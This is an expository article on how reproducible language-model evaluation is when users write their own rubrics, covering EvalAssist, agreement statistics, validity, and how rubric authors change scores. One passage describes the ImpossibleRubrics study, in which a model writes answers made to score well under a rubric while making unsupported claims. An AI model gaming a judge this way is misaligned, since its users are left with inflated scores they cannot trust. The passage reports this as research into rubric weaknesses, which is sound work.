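# Reproducibility of rubric-based evaluation of language model outputs when each user writes the criteria

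## What is evaluation with user-written rubrics, and how is its consistency measured?

Rubric-based evaluation means scoring text against written standards. Examiners have long marked essays this way, and people who build or use language models now score the models' outputs the same way, including summaries, emails and answers to customers. A *criterion* is a stated quality on which an output is scored, such as clarity. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with their definitions, score levels and, in some cases, weights. A *rater* is a human who scores outputs against a rubric. Raters are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called the *judge*, often does the scoring instead.

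Public benchmarks usually come with scoring rules that specialists wrote for general use. Users often want things that no benchmark covers, such as replies in their company's house style, so they write their own criteria in everyday language. The person or model that writes the rubric is the *rubric author*. The judge scores each output, and users compare the scores to make decisions. For example, if one prompt averages 4.2 and another 3.8, a user may conclude that the first is better and put it into production. That conclusion is unreliable if repeating the evaluation would reverse it. *Reproducibility* means that a result holds when someone repeats the evaluation with a stated part of it changed.

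Scores can disagree because users mean different things by the same criterion or because the measurement is inconsistent, and the two look alike in a spreadsheet. For example, a tenant and a building manager may both want "clear" summaries of the same rental contract. The tenant wants them short and free of jargon, while the manager wants every term and condition spelled out so that nobody can later claim to be surprised. If both enter "clear" as their criterion in the same tool, their scores may well disagree, and may even put the same summaries in opposite order, without any fault in the tool. But if the tenant submits the same batch of summaries on Monday and again on Thursday, with the same criterion, and gets different scores, the measurement is at fault.

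### One evaluation, step by step

EvalAssist, a web tool from IBM Research, is one example of a system in which users write every criterion themselves. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) describe a version that more than 700 people at IBM had used, and anyone can now install the software from IBM's EvalAssist project page.

A user first supplies the context, here the rental contract, and can name parts of it so that the criterion can refer to them. The user then fills in a form for one criterion, with a title, a description and any number of answer options, such as "Yes" and "No" or "Excellent", "Good", "Average" and "Poor". Next, the user picks a judge from a menu and pastes in the outputs. The user can also enter the answer they expect for each output, which later makes it easy to see where they and the judge disagree.

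The tool then combines the instructions, rubric, scale and examples into a *judge prompt*, which is everything the judge receives apart from the output. EvalAssist uses a chain of prompts. It first prompts the judge for a free-form assessment of the output under the criterion. With that assessment still in the conversation, it prompts the judge to choose among the user's options. It uses another prompt to condense the assessment into the short explanation shown on screen. A second paper of the same name, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), describes a version in which the judge does not type out its choice. The software computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the highest, which rules out answers that are not on the list.

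The user writes the criterion, while the tool's developers write most of the rest of the judge prompt. Two people who use the same criterion in different tools are therefore not running the same evaluation. Some participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, unable to see the developers' part of the prompt, guessed what it said and added their own instructions, such as telling the judge to review each summary independently of the others.

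EvalAssist also repeats each judgement with the answer options in another order. If the choice changes, the order did some of the work, and a warning in red appears beside the result. The study logged 131 evaluations by 15 practitioners, with open models of 2023 and 2024 as judges, and order effects turned up in 35% of them. (One evaluation covered several outputs, so the rate for a single score was presumably lower.)

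The user first tests the criterion on a handful of outputs, comparing the judge's answers with the expected ones, rewriting the criterion and running it again. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) added a generator of artificial outputs at this stage for users who have too few real ones. Once satisfied, the user exports the criterion to a notebook and runs it over the whole dataset, so a definition of "clear" that someone settled on after reading five summaries may be used to score five thousand.

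In single-output scoring, which EvalAssist calls direct assessment, the judge sees one output and picks an option for it. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two outputs and picks the one that better meets the criterion, so no answer options are needed. To rank a set of outputs, EvalAssist compares every possible pair and computes each output's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. For four summaries, the win rates might be 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Ranking $N$ outputs takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, so four summaries need six and a hundred need 4,950. The order check doubles the number of comparisons.

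Pairwise scoring suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, and it can pick up small differences that a coarse scale would miss. Its weakness is that an output's win rate depends on the other outputs in the batch, so adding a better summary can lower every other win rate. One participant in the IBM study pointed out that a set of uniformly bad outputs still gets a ranking. Of the 15 participants, seven preferred direct assessment, mostly for the control it gave them over individual results, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said that it depended on the task. The group was small and all worked at one company, so the split is weak evidence of what users in general prefer, but the reasons they gave are sensible.

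When outputs are scored one at a time, a yes/no criterion has a single boundary, so a summary that is slightly too long and one that is hopeless both get "No". A graded criterion separates them, but the rubric author has to define more boundaries, and two judges can place each one differently. The choice between yes/no and graded criteria also affects which statistics are appropriate.

The last step combines the scores. EvalAssist's direct assessment handles one criterion at a time, so a user with several has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the tenant has three yes/no criteria (short, free of jargon, and mentions the notice period). A summary that meets two of them scores 0.67 under an average but fails under a rule that requires all three. The same question comes up when several judges score one output. LLM-FACETS (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation tool built partly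 for people who do not program, lets a user send an output to a jury of judges from different companies and take the mean or median of their scores. If three judges give 5, 5 and 2, the mean is 4 and the median is 5. The tool also shows the standard deviation of the scores, as a sign of how closely the judges agree, and flags outliers. In one of its worked scenarios, a pharmacologist writes a rubric for medical accuracy and then reads the judges' reasoning wherever they disagree.

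### What can differ between two evaluations

Each part of this process can change between one evaluation and the next, and each change raises its own question.

| What changes | Question of reproducibility |
|---|---|
| The rubric author | Would another person who wants the same named quality write criteria that lead to the same scores? |
| The wording | Would the same criterion in other words, or the same judge prompt in another layout, lead to the same scores? |
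| The judge and its settings | Would another model, another version of it, or another level of randomness in its output lead to the same scores? |
| The occasion | Would the same judge, with the same prompt, give the same scores tomorrow? Would the same person still write the same criteria? |
| The rule for combining scores | Would the same individual scores, averaged or weighted in another way, lead to the same verdict? |

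What the user wants stays the same when only the rubric's wording, the judge or the occasion of the judge's run changes, so any change in the scores comes from the measurement. Changing the rubric's author is different, because the property manager's rubric should give different scores from the tenant's. A difference between authors is a problem only when they want the same thing. When the same person returns on a different occasion, a change in scores can come from the measurement or from a change in what that person wants. Someone who reads thirty summaries may learn to care more about the notice period, and the scores should then change to reflect that.

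The combining rule is the easiest part to control, since anyone with the individual scores can recompute the total, but researchers often leave it out of their reports, along with much else. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) present a 45-item questionnaire for documenting an evaluation by a judge model. It covers the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full final prompts, and how the final score is produced. They note that published studies still refer to "ChatGPT" without a version. Providers also update or withdraw models without notice, so even a careful report may describe a model that is no longer available.

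Most of the measurements that follow are of *inter-rater agreement*, the degree to which different raters or judges give the same output the same score, or *test-retest consistency*, the degree to which one rater or judge gives the same output the same score on a second occasion. The same statistics serve for both, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the second set of scores came from another judge or from the same judge a week later.

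### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, the share of outputs that received the same score twice, is a simple measure but easy to overinterpret. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives two reasons why percentages from different studies are not comparable. First, agreement by chance depends on the number of options. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time with two options, but only a third of the time with three. A user who replaces "Yes/No" with a three-level scale should therefore expect percent agreement to fall even if the judge is as good as before. Second, chance agreement rises when most items belong to one category. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two people who assign categories at random in those proportions will agree on about 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of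 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is how far the judges' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The chance term $p_e$ is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own pass rate but neither looked at the outputs.

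Suppose two judges apply a yes/no criterion to 100 summaries. Both pass 80 and both fail 5. They split on 15: on 8 of these only judge A passes the summary, and on 7 only judge B does. Agreement is 85%. Judge A has passed 88 summaries and judge B 87, so by chance both would pass $0.88 \times 0.87 = 0.766$ of them and both would fail $0.12 \times 0.13 = 0.016$. That makes $p_e = 0.781$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31$$

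If the 15 splits stay the same but the judges jointly pass 43 summaries and jointly fail 42, agreement is still 85%. The pass rates are now 51% and 50%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is $0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70$.

When one category dominates, the same data can show high agreement and low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, after a 1990 analysis by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a methodological paper from medicine, plots kappa against the share of the more common category and shows the effect once that share passes about 60%. Many evaluations with user-written criteria will be well above that level, since current models satisfy simple criteria most of the time. The paradox appears in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of AI product recommendations across providers, where observed agreement was 95.1%, chance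 agreement was 93.0%, and kappa was 0.29.

A low kappa alongside high agreement can reflect a real problem, although the name "paradox" suggests that kappa has gone wrong, and people sometimes treat it that way. In the lopsided batch of the worked example, at least one judge failed 20 summaries, and both judges failed only 5 of those. In the balanced batch, at least one judge failed 57, and both failed 42 of those. If the user wants the judge to catch bad summaries, the lopsided batch is worse, and the 85% agreement hides this. If the user only wants to know roughly what share of summaries pass, the two judges' pass rates of 88% and 87% are close enough, and the low kappa hardly matters.

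Several alternatives define chance differently. The coefficient S, from the 1950s, assumes that every option is equally likely. For two options it equals what medical researchers call prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* chose to avoid the paradox. Artstein and Poesio object that anyone can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. In a user's rubric, this could be a bottom score that no output ever gets. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as the categories become more unbalanced. For two options the term is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average pass rate. The statistics for the worked example are as follows.

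| Statistic | 80 joint passes, 5 joint fails, 15 splits | 43 joint passes, 42 joint fails, 15 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| S (adjusted kappa) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The agreement coefficients all give the same value on balanced data, but on lopsided data a researcher could correctly report anything from 0.31 to 0.81, depending on the coefficient. The coefficients can also move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems checked companies' annual reports for a certain kind of debt condition. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa for all six pairs of systems and lowered AC1 for all six. The shifts were at most 0.016, but they had opposite signs only because kappa and AC1 define chance agreement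 differently.

It is therefore sensible to report more than one number. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement side by side for this reason. For a yes/no criterion, reporting the four counts (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of disagreement) is even better, because a reader can compute every statistic in the table from them.

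Percent agreement and kappa are also comparable only when they cover the same outputs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance, but their percentage excludes pairs that humans called ties, while their kappa includes ties as a third category. The best judge by kappa had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. With the chance level of one third that they give for this data, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. A good part of the gap must therefore come from leaving ties out of the percentage. Reporting a chance-corrected figure is still good advice, but the size of this gap does not measure how much chance inflates percent agreement.

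### Alpha, intraclass correlation and rank correlation

Basic kappa compares two judges and treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, in proportion either to the distance between the two scores (linear weights) or to the square of that distance (quadratic weights).

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

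$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average observed disagreement between scores for the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Whoever computes alpha chooses how to measure disagreement, using same or different for categories and squared distance for numbers. Alpha can be computed with any number of judges and with missing scores, so it is the usual choice when five raters have each scored a different part of the batch. Because it pools everyone's scores before computing chance, a consistently lenient judge and an erratic one both lower it, and the result doesn't distinguish between them. Lopsided scores can also distort alpha in the same way as kappa. Despite its name, the statistic for several raters that many papers report as "Fleiss's kappa" also pools the scores and, as Artstein and Poesio explain, is not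 a generalisation of Cohen's kappa.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and asks how much of their variation reflects the outputs. In its strictest common form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

where the three terms are variance components: the variation due to differences between outputs, to some judges being stricter than others, and to everything else. A looser form drops the middle term and so forgives strictness. Papers do not always say which one they used, and the difference can be large.

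Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, looks only at order. It equals 1 when two judges rank the outputs identically, whatever scores they gave.

These measures can give very different results for the same scores. For example, a lenient judge might score four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a strict judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judges never give the same score, so percent agreement is zero and plain kappa is about −0.23, but their rank correlation is 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa and alpha with squared distances are both 0.71. The ICC is 0.77 for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency. The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. A tenant who will read only the top-ranked summary can use either judge, but a property manager who sends out every summary that scores 4 or more will send two with the lenient judge and one with the strict judge.

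The ICC also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. Removing the best and worst of the four summaries lowers the strict ICC from 0.77 to 0.50, although neither judge has changed. A user who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible summaries will therefore get a higher ICC than they would in a production system whose summaries are all fairly good. The ICC calculation also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but these steps may not be equal on a scale running from "Poor" to "Excellent".

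Graded scores that cluster at one level cause the same problem as pass/fail verdicts that are mostly passes. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports weighted kappa and Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) in addition to its main statistics. For quality ratings, which fell mostly into one category, the chance-corrected figures differed greatly from the main ones. For a count of citation reasons, which spread well across its range, linear-weighted kappa was 0.91, quadratic-weighted kappa 0.85 and the correlation 0.86, all consistent with the main statistics.

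### Why 0.67 and 0.8 are conventions

The most commonly cited thresholds are 0.8, above which data count as reliable, and 0.67, above which they support tentative conclusions, so a score of 0.70 supports only tentative conclusions. Both thresholds are conventions with no mathematical derivation. They come from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's advice for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and computational linguists adopted them in the 1990s along with kappa.

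The verbal labels for levels of agreement are not fixed either. Most medical studies of agreement use a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, who described it as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of such studies. On their scale, the 0.31 of the worked example is "fair" and the 0.70 is "substantial". On a scale by Byrt, which the review of brain-imaging reports used, they are "slight" and "good". *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on automated attacks on language models, calls 0.70 "moderate".

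A kappa estimated from 100 outputs is also imprecise, which can make a fixed cut-off hard to apply. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, which includes both thresholds. The interval around the kappa of 0.31 runs from about 0.05 to 0.58. The choice of chance model can also change the verdict. Artstein and Poesio cite work showing that using individual rather than pooled pass rates can put the same data on different sides of 0.67.

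They themselves hold that whether agreement is sufficient depends on the purpose, which seems right. Someone who compares two prompts by their average scores over a thousand summaries can tolerate a lot of scatter in individual scores, as long as it does not favour one prompt, but someone who relies on the judge alone to reject individual summaries cannot. Chehbouni and colleagues likewise accept that moderate agreement may be enough if it suits the intended use.

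### Consistency and validity

All these statistics compare one set of scores with another. They do not measure *validity*, which is whether a score measures what its user wants to measure. A judge that passes every summary under 150 words and fails the rest will always give the same answers. The tenant may be content with it for a while, since he likes short summaries, but it checks only length and will also pass a short summary full of legal Latin.

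The same formula can measure either validity or reliability, which is one source of confusion. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement with a trusted standard is often called validity, and agreement with another rater is often called reliability. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judge was compared with. Validity requires some consistency, because random scores cannot track anything, but consistency is never sufficient. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses of an event, who may agree on a wrong account because they share a prejudice.

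Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. The most repeatable, the small open model Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest consistency of 0.992. It also had a strong position bias. When each pair was shown in both orders, the answer in position A won at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa against those answers was 0.29. A user who checked only whether scores repeated would have picked the worst of these judges as the best. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) found that research on judges had examined test-retest consistency extensively but had paid little attention to whether judges measure the intended quality.

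Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a test of whether a judge's verdict stays the same under irrelevant edits to a text and changes under relevant ones. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A change of register or formatting should therefore not affect the verdict, but an equally small change from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" should. Human annotators, not a model, decided which edits were relevant. Across seven judges and four subject areas, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They compare this stability to that of a thermometer fixed at one reading.

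Some of that insensitivity may come from the scoring, because the test applied a cutoff to a graded score, and a score can drop without crossing the cutoff. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain away, and repeating the same inputs could not have revealed it. The same study also shows that agreement with human labels is weaker evidence than it looks. A rule that used only the surface form of the answers, not their quality, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with about half for random guessing.

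Adding judges does not by itself show whether their agreement is correct. If four systems make the same mistake on one document, their outputs are identical to those of four systems that are right about another. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows that no statistic computed from the outputs alone can distinguish these cases. Detecting a shared mistake therefore requires information beyond the outputs.

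When a user writes the rubric, scores have to be checked against what that user meant, because nobody can look up whether a summary of a rental contract is clear. Chen and colleagues stress that whether an edit is relevant depends on the criterion. For example, a property manager and a tenant may mean different things by "clear". Deleting the sentence about the deposit from a summary should lower the manager's score, but the tenant's may stay the same, or rise because the summary is shorter. If a judge receives only the word "clear" and leaves the score unchanged, it may be measuring what the tenant meant, but it cannot be measuring what the manager meant, even if it gives the same score the next day.

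## Do different people write the same criteria?

Research on text generation from before language models were used as judges offers evidence of how often people mean different things by the same criterion. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed two decades of papers from the field's specialist conferences and found 165 that reported a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, under 204 different names. The reviewers used whatever definitions, instructions and questions the papers supplied to work out what each evaluation had actually assessed, and counted 71 distinct qualities.

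Many of the 204 names were therefore synonyms, which is fairly harmless. Using one name for several qualities is worse, because it makes scores look comparable when they are not. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings or combinations of meanings. Some papers used it for grammaticality, others for readability, and others for how human the text sounded. "Readability" had ten meanings, "coherence" eight, and "clarity" four. One meaning of "clarity" was whether the text conveyed the content of its source correctly, which is closer to what the property manager wants from a summary of the rental contract than to what the tenant wants.

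The papers did not define the quality being rated for 279 of the 478 evaluations, did not give the question that raters answered for 311, and did not name the quality for 98. Researchers writing for publication have more reason to be careful than someone who types "clear" into a form to compare two prompts, so user-written rubrics are unlikely to be better defined unless the tool requires a description.

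The figure of 71 is uncertain. When nine of the reviewers independently labelled the same ten papers, their Krippendorff's alpha on which quality an evaluation had assessed was 0.12, and the five who agreed best reached only 0.25. They revised their guidelines once more before the final count, but another team would probably have reached a different number. They attribute the low agreement to missing information in the papers and to a strict test, since one reviewer might assign a single quality to a name where another assigned three. A judge that receives one word has much less information than these specialists, who had the whole paper.

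### Experts, lay users and models

The papers in that review covered different tasks, so some of the variety in their criteria was to be expected. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) held the tasks fixed. They recruited five dietitians and five mathematics teachers as experts, and ten lay users who had previously seen a nutrition professional or had help with their studies. Five language models also wrote criteria for the same tasks. The nutrition prompts concerned a breakfast cereal, a diet for someone with Crohn's disease, and weight loss. The mathematics prompts asked for a hint, feedback on a pupil's mistake, and an explanation of quadratic equations. Participants worked alone, writing criteria from the prompt and then revising them after reading three outputs.

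For the cereal prompt, one dietitian would accept only products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its effects. An output could easily satisfy any one of these criteria and fail the other two.

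The averages show the same pattern. Before seeing any output, dietitians wrote 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions the system should ask the user, while lay users and models wrote none. Lay users wrote 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, while dietitians wrote none. In mathematics, the models wrote 4.2 criteria about whether the concepts were right, teachers wrote 0.8, and lay users wrote none.

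Most of these are probably real differences in what people want. A dietitian cares whether the advice is safe, while a client cares whether they can follow it. Disagreement between people in the same role is more troubling for reproducibility, and the study contains at least one example. After reading the explanations of quadratic equations, one high-school mathematics teacher added that the output should not describe what the discriminant does (it is the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions there are). Another high-school mathematics teacher wanted the implications of the discriminant included. The same paragraph would therefore gain credit under one rubric and lose it under the other, although both teachers presumably wanted an explanation that a pupil could learn from.

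It is hard to tell from the criteria alone whether the two teachers disagree about teaching or merely reacted to different passages. Szymanski and colleagues describe the groups through averages and examples, which do not show how much one dietitian's list overlapped with another's. With five people in each group, any measure of overlap would be rough anyway. They also found that models wrote generic criteria tied closely to the prompt, but this may not hold for current models, because the study used models from August 2024 and gave them deliberately minimal instructions.

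Some participants deliberately left a criterion broad to mark a point that people ought to discuss. This is reasonable when the reader is a colleague, but a judge will produce a score instead of a discussion, based on whichever interpretation of the criterion it happens to use.

Even people who evaluate models for a living find it difficult to state what they want. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight data scientists and engineers as they used EvaluLLM, an earlier IBM Research tool. Its users type criteria into an empty text box, and a judge compares outputs in pairs. All eight participants had the same task of finding the best model for writing news headlines. One said that it was "hard in your own mind to figure out" what makes a title good. Another struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing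 any headlines. Participants commonly named each criterion, defined it and assigned it a score, but some wrote a step-by-step scoring procedure.

Participants also tended to start with accuracy and turn to style later, over several rounds. A rubric therefore depends partly on when its writer stopped, and two people who want the same headline could produce different rubrics because one ran out of time before adding style criteria. Pan and colleagues report themes from the interviews but not how much the eight sets of criteria differed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

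Several participants asked for templates they could adapt. Templates would make rubrics more alike, but partly because users would accept the template author's idea of a good headline in place of their own. That would improve reproducibility without necessarily improving validity.

### How a different rubric changes the winner

One of the eight objected to EvaluLLM's single win rate because an output can win in several ways. For example, suppose summary X of the rental contract is short and plain but omits several terms, while summary Y is longer, drier and nearly complete. Under the tenant's rubric, X scores 5 on clarity and 2 on completeness, and Y scores 3 on clarity and 4 on completeness. The total is a weighted average.

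| Meaning of "clarity" | Weights (clarity/completeness) | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and free of jargon | 60/40 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 | X |
| Short and free of jargon | 30/70 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7 | Y |
| Leaves no doubt about what each side owes | 60/40 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 | Y |

In the top two rows, every individual score is the same and only the weights differ. If $w$ is the weight on clarity, X leads Y by

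$$w(5-3) + (1-w)(2-4) = 4w - 2$$

so X wins whenever clarity carries more than half the weight. At exactly half, which is what a plain average amounts to, the two summaries tie at 3.5. Recomputing the totals is enough to reveal this kind of disagreement.

The bottom row returns to 60/40 weights and changes only the definition of clarity, to one the property manager might write. X now scores 2 on clarity and Y scores 5. Y is ahead on both criteria, so it wins under any weights, and the tenant and the manager could not reach agreement by changing them. The new definition also makes the weights misleading. A summary that leaves no doubt about what each side owes has to be fairly complete, so the manager's rubric rewards completeness twice, although its stated weight is still only 40%.

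A spreadsheet with columns headed "clarity" and "completeness" would show the new weights but not the new definition. Someone would have to read both rubrics and run the judge again to discover that the definition caused the difference.

The numbers in this example are invented and favor the argument. If Y had been better than X on every criterion under both definitions, neither change would have affected the verdict. Only measurement can show how often rubrics written by different people reverse a verdict in practice.

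### When a model writes the rubric again

To measure this directly, researchers could give many people the same task, have each person write a rubric, and use every rubric to score the same outputs with the same judge. Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria from 20 people but did not compare the scores those criteria would produce. An easier experiment is to have a model write the rubric several times. This is only a stand-in for different people, but because the model, prompt and task stay the same, differences in the scores cannot be explained by differences in what the rubric writers want.

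Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on software tasks in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. In their method, a model reads a project's code and a problem description, then writes about ten yes/no criteria for a good fix, each weighted from 1 to 3. A judge checks a proposed fix (a patch) against the criteria. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets, from 0 to 1. For each of 100 tasks, they generated three rubrics independently, and the judge scored four patches five times under each rubric.

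The five scores for a patch under a single rubric had an average standard deviation of 0.0200. The standard deviation of a patch's mean score across the three rubrics averaged 0.0814, about four times as much. The choice of rubric therefore contributed roughly sixteen times as much variance as the judge's repeated runs. A test that only reran the judge under the same rubric would have found the system very consistent, because it would have missed the variation between rubrics.

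The order of the patches also changed. Gerek and colleagues found that two rubrics put the four patches in the same order on 33, 34 or 37 of the 100 tasks, depending on the pair. With the rubric fixed, the order was identical in all five runs on 63 tasks, even though this test was stricter: all five runs had to match, while the comparison between rubrics used averages of five scores. Still, two random orderings of four patches would match only about 4% of the time (ignoring ties), so the rubrics had a good deal in common.

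The three sets of rubrics averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per task, and the share of the weight given to each of four broad areas, such as side effects on the rest of the code, differed by at most half a percentage point. The variation came from the particular criteria, so a quick look at the rubrics' size and balance would not have revealed it.

Results were more consistent across rubric sets when pooled over many tasks. Gerek and colleagues also calculated how often a patch that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them. Over 77 tasks, the averages under the three sets of rubrics were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, too close to show a clear difference. Each task had its own rubric, so badly chosen criteria in different rubrics could offset one another, much as they might when averaging over several rubric authors.

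Users of a tool such as EvalAssist usually don't get this benefit, because they apply one rubric to a whole dataset. If the rubric favours one prompt's style, evaluating more outputs will make the user more confident in choosing the wrong prompt.

Rubrics that the same model writes for the same question can also get opposite pass/fail verdicts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases in which a question requires a definite answer that the accompanying documents cannot support. A model writes a rubric for the question, and another model writes an answer designed to score well under that rubric. The rubric fails if this answer makes unsupported claims and still scores at least as high as an honest one. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 test cases. In 27 of the 45, some rubrics failed and others did not.

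That is 60%, but there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. Qin and colleagues picked these 45 environments because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them. Using more rubrics also gives more chances for one to differ from the rest. Two other models each wrote three rubrics per environment, and their verdicts were mixed in 7 and 12 of the 45. In repeat runs under identical conditions, 3 of 22 verdicts flipped, so some of the mixing probably comes from steps other than writing the rubrics.

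The figures from coding seem more likely to understate the variation between users than to overstate it, but this is a guess. People differ in training and experience, so their rubrics probably vary more than those one model writes from one prompt. A word like "clear" also leaves more room for interpretation than a bug report, which specifies what a good fix must do. On the other hand, a person with a definite purpose may return to the same few points every time, while a model without such a purpose may not.

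### How closely model-written rubrics match human ones

Tools increasingly offer to draft the rubric, so a model often helps write it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such drafts match what people write. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and each pair has a human rubric. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction alone, then a senior reviewer merged the two versions and kept the criteria on which there was consensus. Most of the merged rubrics had four to six yes/no criteria.

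Five methods of generating rubrics with a model recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method that reached 54% started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, which is too harsh, because a sensible criterion can be missing from someone else's list of five.

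The matching rule was also strict. Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, and the model that applied the rule agreed with a human on 79% of a sample. Merging complicates the result further, because a model's criterion could match one that a single annotator wrote and the reviewer then dropped. Interpreting the 54% requires knowing how much of one annotator's rubric the other annotator recovered, which a merged rubric doesn't show. The 54% is excellent if two careful people share only 60% of their criteria, but poor if they share 95%.

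The choice of rubric affected the verdicts. Two human raters judged 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. They picked the answer the benchmark marks as correct 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. The raters and the answers were the same, so at least 31 of every 100 verdicts must have changed with the rubric. Seven judge models showed a similar gap: they were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics than with their own. The gap is probably smaller on everyday outputs, because the benchmark consists of deliberately difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer is longer or better formatted.

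One of the reversals shows how hard it can be to say which rubric is wrong. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model-written rubric rewards a correct calculation from an assumed one, so an answer that assumes 3% wins only under the model-written rubric. Zhang and colleagues treat the human rubric as the standard, which is sensible for financial advice, but a user who only wanted a rough idea might well have written the model's version. Some of the gap between human and model rubrics may therefore be a difference in preferences that the benchmark counts as error.

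Two rubrics that share few criteria can still lead to the same verdicts, so counting shared criteria cannot replace comparing the scores. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time when given two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% of the time when given eight. Because an answer that is good in one way is often good in others, two people who each write a few sound criteria may agree on most winners even if their lists have little in common.

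### Why approval of a rubric is not enough

Benchmark developers often ask experts to check finished rubrics. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks in law and finance, expert agreement with the rubrics was 93.9%. Such high agreement is good evidence that the criteria are reasonable, but it does not show that the same experts would have written them.

Suppose there are twenty reasonable criteria for a summary of a rental contract, and each expert writes a rubric by picking six of them at random. Every expert would approve all six of a colleague's criteria, so the approval rate would be 100%. Yet two experts' rubrics would share, on average, only $6 \times 6 / 20 = 1.8$ criteria, or 30% of each rubric. Real experts' rubrics would overlap more than this, because experts do not choose at random and nearly all of them would include the rent. But the approval rate would be 100%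 regardless of the overlap, so it cannot be used to estimate the overlap.

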